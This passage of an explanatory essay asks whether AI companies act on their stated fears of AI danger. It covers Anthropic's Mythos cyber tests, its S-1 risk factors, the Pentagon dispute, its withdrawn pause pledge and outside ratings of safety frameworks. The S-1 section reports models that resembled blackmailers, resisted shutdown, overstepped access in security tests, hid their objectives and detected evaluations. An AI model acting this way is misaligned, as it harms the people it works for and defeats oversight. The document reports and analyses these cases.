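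Anthropic's official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on April 7 and stated that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without exposing it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Maintainers had fixed the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them.

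Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

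Two weeks later, Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to telling people "we have built a bomb, we were about to drop it on your head", then offering them a bomb shelter for $100 million. He suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in a few hands, and said OpenAI would lean toward wider releases.

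Altman was wrong about who was paying the $100 million. Anthropic was giving it to partners as credits, which served as a free sample. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) the model processed as input and $125 for every million it generated. Anthropic also announced that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on several programming tests, which is more relevant to selling the model than to its danger. By June, Anthropic was selling Claude Security, a product that uses its publicly available models to find and fix flaws.

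Altman was a competitor, and his own company, OpenAI, had withheld GPT-2. He has also been accused of selling solutions to problems that OpenAI helps create. Belsunces Gonçalves points to Altman's other company, Worldcoin, which presents itself as an identity and financial system for the age of AI.

### What the tests showed

Outsiders could check the claims this time, unlike in 2019. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body with no product to sell. In one type of test, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could do the expert-level tasks of this type before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

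The institute also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment.

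These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no staff trying to stop the attack, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gave it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous, but does not show how dangerous it was.

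Within about a month, a newer version did better, taking over "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute had twice raised its estimate of how fast such abilities were growing. In November 2025, it thought they were doubling every eight months, or growing slightly less than threefold in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted.

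GPT-5.5's result supports both sides of the argument. A rival's model had made a similar leap, so Anthropic had not invented the danger. But Mythos Preview was also less exceptional than the publicity suggested, and withholding it gave defenders only a short head start. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

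By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was giving access to about 150 more organizations in fields such as power, water and healthcare. This work was useful even if the motive was purely to win customers. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, which involved a later Mythos model, made it hard to argue that the danger was only a marketing claim.

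### When Anthropic had to play the danger down

Anthropic withheld its most capable models from the public only briefly. On June 2, it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Ten days later, the public was already using a new model, Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic described as much more effective than those of any earlier model. A skeptic could reasonably ask how the problem had become manageable so quickly.

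Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that many users complained that the safeguards blocked too much. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to catch people trying to get around the safeguards, a policy that it said "carries real costs for us with customers".

Anthropic suffered a larger setback on June 12, when the US government, citing national security, ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. It believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned a little over two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls.

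In its statement, Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws, that other companies' public models could find them too, and that Fable 5's risks were comparable to those of models already in use. It had earlier announced Mythos Preview as a turning point for cybersecurity. Both claims may have been accurate, since they concerned different models with different safeguards. The government's order was about the bypass and may have had nothing to do with Anthropic's earlier warnings. But Anthropic had spent the spring telling officials that models like these could threaten national security, which cannot have made it easier to persuade them in June that Fable 5 did not.

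## What do AI companies tell investors about the danger?

Anthropic chose when and how to tell the public about Mythos Preview. It had less freedom in October 2026, when it described its risks to potential investors. Securities law makes it expensive for a company to tell investors something false or leave out something important, but adding a warning costs very little. The State of AI, a news site, was therefore half right when it argued in September 2026 that extinction was "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, and that a prospectus would be different because directors have to sign it and banks have to underwrite it.

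### How risk factors work

To offer shares to the public, companies file a document called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Its risk factors section must discuss the material facts that make the investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts consider both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be, so even an unlikely disaster can be material if it is large enough.

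Investors can sue if the S-1 misstated a material fact, or omitted one that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the officers who signed and the underwriting banks are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Interviews carry less legal risk, because shareholders who sue over a chief executive's remarks to a journalist generally have to prove that the executive lied or was reckless.

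Lawyers therefore warn about almost everything they can think of, since an extra paragraph is a small burden compared with the billions of dollars a missing warning could cost. The SEC discourages generic warnings, but a company whose warnings run past 15 pages only has to add a short summary. Courts are also less likely to find an optimistic forecast misleading if specific warnings accompany it.

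In a February post on a securities-law blog, *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, Ervine (2026) wondered half-jokingly whether AI companies would warn investors about the end of humanity. The companies' own chief executives had talked about it in public, so it would look strange to promise investors that AI could transform the world without mentioning that it could also end it, even though nobody would be left to sue or worry about share prices.

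Amodei had already publicly estimated the odds of a catastrophe, which gave Anthropic's lawyers a good reason to warn investors about one whether or not anyone at the company feared it. The warning is therefore weak evidence of fear. Statements about what has already happened are more informative, because a company can mislead investors by presenting a past event as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim that Alphabet had done this with a security flaw it had already found.

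### What Anthropic warned investors about

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became public on October 26, Anthropic wrote that people "within our organization" and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. This is the filing's most quoted sentence, and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it at length.

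The sentence in the S-1 reports a concern without saying that the company shares it, so it would be true even if the concern were unfounded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it downplays the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. He thinks the danger is severe, so he might find most legal descriptions of it too mild. But in September, Evan Hubinger had said that he and his colleagues shared the fear, and that Anthropic had no plan yet to align a superintelligence. Investors who read only the sentence in the S-1 would learn that some staff were worried, but they could easily assume that the company knew which safeguards were appropriate.

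Anthropic was blunter about its present models, telling investors that the most capable ones "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It also called its safeguards against misuse "incomplete" and acknowledged that people had already got around them.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. Anthropic was probably referring at least partly to an experiment it published in 2025, in which an AI system blackmailed a fictional company's manager in a simulation. It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organizations' real systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it found to become an administrator, collected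 more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If that turned out to be false, the company could face much more legal trouble than it would over any statement about AI's danger to humanity.

Several of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to notice a problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company's measurements of their alignment may become less reliable. Models may also recognize when someone is testing them, which Anthropic called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic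 warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report that appeared a month before the prospectus was published.

Claude also writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned investors that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. The plan Samuel Marks described, in which AI systems align their successors, could fail in this way.

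In its S-1, Anthropic presented even the gravest risks as threats to its business. It warned that a catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer to cover, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". That matters to shareholders because the company would have to pay for whatever its insurers did not. It also warned that an accident at another company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic too. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and thinks AI needs a second prospectus for the public. The omission reflects a gap in the law more than a failing of Anthropic's, since risk disclosures are meant to protect people who buy shares.

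### Competition and the cost of safety

Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It also warned that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that using AI in its own research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The company was asking people to invest in a method that it said might outrun its own controls. Because Anthropic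 disclosed this conflict, shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned, but the disclosure doesn't resolve it.

Anthropic told investors that safety work is "resource-intensive" and competes with chips and salaries for limited funds. The returns on it are unclear. The company also said it believed the market would reward reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. It did not give investors a figure for its safety spending, though it had said earlier in September that safety used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July.

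Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. If he is right, it probably does so because shareholders would bear those costs. Hubinger's posts on X were more alarming than the best-known sentence in Anthropic's prospectus. Critics who think fear is good marketing would expect the opposite, because the prospectus is where Anthropic was asking for the most money.

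### How long the list is, and why

Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in Anthropic's filing, or about 28%. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus, or about 14%. Mills reports that Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's filing.

Anthropic's warnings are more unusual in content than in length. The comparison with Meta makes Anthropic look more unusual than it is, because Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words to describe its risks, though few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction. Much of Anthropic's list still covers ordinary commercial risks, such as its dispute with the Pentagon and local opposition to data centers. The company has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, partly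 under contracts that require minimum payments even if customers leave. Shareholders could lose everything because of those commitments, even if no AI misbehaves.

### What investors did

Despite the warnings, Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest in history. It raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. The shares sold for $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to SmartAsset. They opened at $111.50 on November 19 (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*) and closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

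The gains soon disappeared. On November 24, the shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). By December 4 they had recovered to $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

Investors who sue over an S-1 generally measure their losses from the offering price, so the fall below $83 shows why lawyers draft the document so carefully. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, so each dollar below that price adds nearly $1 billion in possible claims. The buyers could recover money only if they found something false or missing in the S-1, and its 93 pages of warnings make that harder.

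Anthropic's share price can't show how likely investors think extinction is. Extinction would destroy the value of every other investment too, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer government bonds to Anthropic. People who bought the shares may have thought the talk of extinction was exaggerated, or they may have taken it seriously. The price could reflect worries about smaller disasters, such as an attack that bankrupts the company but leaves the stock market open, though it also moves with interest rates, sales and much else. The S-1 contained little news about extinction anyway, because Anthropic's leaders had been warning about it for years.

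### Other AI companies' filings

Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern times to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. If that is right, SpaceX did not go as far when it listed in June, although Musk has been warning about AI since at least 2014. A company's lawyers evidently don't have to use the strongest language just because its chief executive has expressed fears in public. Anthropic's sentence is therefore slightly better evidence of concern inside the company than one would expect from a legal disclosure. The comparison is limited, though, because AI is only one part of SpaceX's business and nearly all of Anthropic's.

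OpenAI would be a closer comparison, but its risk factors are not public. It filed a draft prospectus confidentially, according to *AI: Anthropic’s S-1* (Parekh, 2026).

Older filings by other companies are much milder. Before Anthropic filed, Ervine ran a quick search of the SEC's database and found companies warning that their reputations might suffer if their AI proved "controversial" because of its effects on human rights, privacy or employment. In Ervine's summary, a company's investors might lose money if customers think its AI might destroy humanity.

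### What the largest companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies say about the risks of AI. It covered the 100 largest listed companies in the world and 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers searched the companies' websites in January and February 2026 and ended up with 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model compared each passage about AI with a list of 24 risks, and people checked the results. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognized anywhere that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. The researchers also emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied.

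Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. To estimate the figure for the largest 1,000, the researchers counted each randomly chosen company nine times, because those 100 companies stood for all 900 ranked from 101 to 1,000. They arrived at 62%, with a margin of about eight points either way. Most of the companies that did acknowledge risks mentioned familiar ones:

| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
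|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0.0% |

The researchers compared these figures with their earlier survey, in which experts rated harm from AI by 2030. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that the experts considered worst than other risks. It is not surprising that a food company doesn't mention misalignment, since it doesn't train AI models and can do little about the models' goals.

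Omissions are harder to excuse at companies that do train such models. The 100 largest companies included 13 developers of general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. The developers acknowledged an average of about eight of the 24 risks, against about three for the whole group. Eleven of the 13 mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned misalignment. One more company would have raised the misalignment figure from 15% to 23%, still far below the 85% for discrimination.

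Lawyers tend to list every risk they can, but they evidently leave some out. Discrimination has led to lawsuits and fines, so a company can easily explain how it might lose money from it. Misalignment had produced few such costs by early 2026, and a company that mentioned it when its rivals did not might have alarmed investors for no legal benefit. Some of the developers may also have described the same problem more vaguely, as unreliable or unexpected behavior, which would count under a different heading.

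Saeri and colleagues caution that a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. They sampled only listed companies, which at the time excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, the two whose leaders had warned most about extinction. If they repeated the study now, Anthropic would be among the 100 largest companies. They also collected nearly all their documents before the summer's break-ins, after which Meta, Google and others had incidents of their own to explain to shareholders.

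## Do companies act on their fears when it costs them?

Acknowledging a danger in an annual report or prospectus costs a company almost nothing. Delaying a product, accepting the loss of a customer, or giving safety researchers chips that could have trained the next model costs far more. These acts are therefore better evidence of what the company's leaders believe, but only under certain conditions, which economists worked out decades ago.

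### Cheap talk and costly signals

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an expensive act can reveal what someone privately knows. Suppose employers would pay an able worker 2 and a less able one 1, but cannot tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker 0.5. If employers pay the higher wage to anyone with 1.5 units, the extra 1 in wages is worth it for an able worker, who spends 0.75 on schooling, but not for a less able one, who would spend 1.5. Employers can then identify the able workers by their diplomas, even if they learned nothing at school.

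An expensive act is evidence that a company's leaders are afraid only if it would be a worse deal for leaders who were pretending. Delaying a launch loses an AI company the same revenue whether or not its leaders are afraid, but frightened leaders get something in return, because they think the delay makes a disaster less likely.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied messages that the sender loses nothing by sending. This cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and listener want roughly the same thing, but it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge. In their best-known example, an expert knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to guess too high. If the expert wants the guess to be 0.1 too high, the expert can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the gap is 0.25 or more, the listener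 learns nothing. A p(doom) may work similarly. A chief executive may be able to convince the public that the danger is considerable, but the public has little reason to treat 25% differently from 15%.

Giving up a large contract can be much stronger evidence of a leader's sincerity than a public warning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 sincere leaders and 100 insincere ones. 90% of the sincere leaders warn the public, and so do 60% of the insincere ones, because a warning is easy to give and attracts attention. That makes 90 sincere warnings and 60 insincere ones, so a warning raises the probability that a leader is sincere from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that, among the leaders who warned, 30% of the sincere ones and 5% of the insincere ones would also give up a large contract. That leaves 27 sincere leaders and 3 insincere ones, which raises the probability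 to 90%.

Inaction is much less informative, because most of the sincere leaders in the example don't act either. Among the leaders who warned but kept the contract, 63 are sincere and 57 are not, so the probability that a leader is sincere falls only from 60% to about 53%.

Real leaders don't divide neatly into sincere and insincere. Someone may be afraid enough to give up some revenue but not to give up the lead. Leaders can also make costly choices for reasons other than fear. If the publicity were good enough for 15% of the insincere leaders to give up the contract, the probability that a leader who gave it up was sincere would be 75% instead of 90%. Motives can also differ within a company. One executive may support a delay out of fear, and another because the product still has bugs.

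### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic probably took the most expensive stand of any frontier AI company when it refused to lift two restrictions on military use of Claude. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

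Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* reports that officials gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February 2026, threatening to end its government contracts and label it a "supply chain risk". They also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to obtain Claude without the safeguards.

Amodei refused on February 26. The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. He did not object to military work as such. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called using AI to defend democracies existentially important and noted that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

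President Trump then said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The government typically gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

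Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not use a contract dispute to punish Anthropic more broadly.

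On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought Hegseth's concerns reasonable, including his concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but under Lin's ruling it cannot forbid them to do other business with Anthropic.

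On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced whether it would rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

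### What the refusal cost, and what it gained

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In March, however, Amodei (2026) assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Anthropic has reason to show large damages as a plaintiff and to calm its customers as a supplier. Both statements could be true if a few large buyers account for most of the loss, or if unaffected customers hesitated anyway. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo buying its products.

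The contract was worth less than 1% of the $30 billion Anthropic had raised from investors in February. The blacklisting cost more, and officials had threatened it before Amodei refused, so he knew roughly what he was risking.

Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of ideological posturing. A milder charge is that the refusal helped the company's reputation. Anthropic markets itself as trustworthy, and had already put up billboards around San Francisco that read "AI that you can trust", according to Bloomberg Businessweek. The head of the insurer AIG told the magazine that he chose Anthropic for its focus on trustworthiness and on citing its data sources accurately. Refusing the Pentagon presumably also pleased employees who had joined out of concern about how people would use AI.

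These benefits make the refusal weaker evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's losses suggest. But if Anthropic had acted only for its image, it would have had to value that goodwill above all its federal business and accept a national-security blacklisting in the year it hoped to go public. The appeals court then counted Anthropic's principles against it, because a supplier that limits how its product is used might later interfere with the product. The simplest explanation is that Amodei meant what he said about weapons and surveillance.

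Amodei's refusal to give in to the Pentagon does not show whether fear of extinction determines how fast Anthropic develops AI. Neither of the restrictions he insisted on slowed the development of Claude, and someone who thought the talk of extinction absurd could have insisted on both. Anthropic's promise to pause development was a more direct test, and the company withdrew that promise two days before the refusal.

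### Anthropic's promise to pause

The promise was part of a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

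Anthropic had already relaxed some details of its safety policy before 2026, according to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, it decided that its third level of security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, reasoning that the few employees capable of such a theft hardly affected the risk.

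That same month, Anthropic put the third level of safeguards in its policy into effect for the first time. It was not sure that its models had crossed the threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. This is the best example of the original policy working as Anthropic intended, although the company later described the cost as reasonable.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests of dangerous abilities were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, American politics had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by making the higher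 levels easy to meet, but said that this would undermine its spirit.

An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic was defending its decision not to promise to stop with the same race argument it had first used to justify building AI.

The current policy still includes promises about delay, but they depend on what rivals do:

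| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
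| A rival has a better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for the situation Anthropic says it worries about, in which a careless rival is close behind. In that situation, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic could always have revised its promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the rewritten policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably, and holds the company responsible for that. A commenter on the post at LessWrong was less forgiving, saying that Anthropic employees had told them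 "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but thinks it better to break a promise openly now than silently later. That is fair, but breaking a promise, even openly, is reason to trust the next one less. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before keeping it required a major sacrifice. Its chief executive and another officer propose changes to the policy and its board approves them, so the people the promise was meant to restrain could always release themselves from it.

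### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

The new policy soon faced a test over one of its thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal pace, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, double the pace means two years' improvement in one, or 81-fold (nine times nine).

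In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

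Anthropic released its next models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. The next day it told the SEC that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

No pause followed. The policy calls for Anthropic to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or models, test Claude's alignment systematically and publish the findings for outside review. These are sensible measures, and some will cost money. Anthropic would have to delay if it had clear evidence that it was ahead and that no rival would soon catch up, but it could hardly claim that with OpenAI and Google so close. Under the original policy, it would have had to stop if it lacked the required safeguards, though outsiders cannot know whether it would have lacked them.

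Anthropic deserves some credit for telling investors about the threshold nine days before its shares began trading, based on a forecast. But the admission carried less risk than it would have a year earlier, because it no longer threatened to stop the company's work. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

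### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its promises conditional ten months before Anthropic did. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, it said it would release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing any model it still rated "critical". In April 2025, it replaced these rules with requirements for adequate safeguards, and said it might relax those requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

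Google DeepMind's commitment was less definite from the start. In May 2024, it said that if a model reached a dangerous threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it added that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That September, it widened the framework to cover AI that manipulates people and gave more attention to models that might resist human control, but it did not make a firmer commitment to stop.

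By February 2026, all three companies had made at least some of their safeguards conditional on what the others did. Each can defend this with the race argument, but because all three have done it, they can all cite one another as a reason to continue.

### How outside researchers graded the promises

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies for the organization SaferAI. They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas. These were identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them with safeguards and governing the whole process. A criterion that a company never mentioned scored 0%, and a vague phrase such as "we may consider" scored less than a firm commitment. One or two researchers did the first scoring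 and two others reviewed it. The results included these:

| Company | Identifying | Analyzing | Treating | Governing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
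| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The scores are low partly because they compare AI companies with older industries that had decades to develop their methods. But a company could score 54% by copying the best existing provision on every criterion, so much of the gap is a matter of choice. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without a stated limit, no one can show that a company has exceeded it.

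A leader's warnings don't reliably predict the company's promises. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top scores, as one might expect. But xAI scored lower than Meta, even though Musk has long warned about AI and Meta's chief executive plays the danger down. Google DeepMind also scored just below Meta. The order depends on the method, though. AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

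Stelling and colleagues graded policy documents, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. Scoring also involves judgment, and SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third, with 24%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still included the promise to pause.

xAI illustrates how far a policy and a company's conduct can diverge. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the published test results it had committed to share. Its draft framework had contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the following month, left the limits out. California can now fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives such promises some force, though $1 million is a trivial sum for a frontier AI company.

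### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually measurable promise to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence. A new "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to solve the main technical problems within four years.

Less than a year later, both men had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

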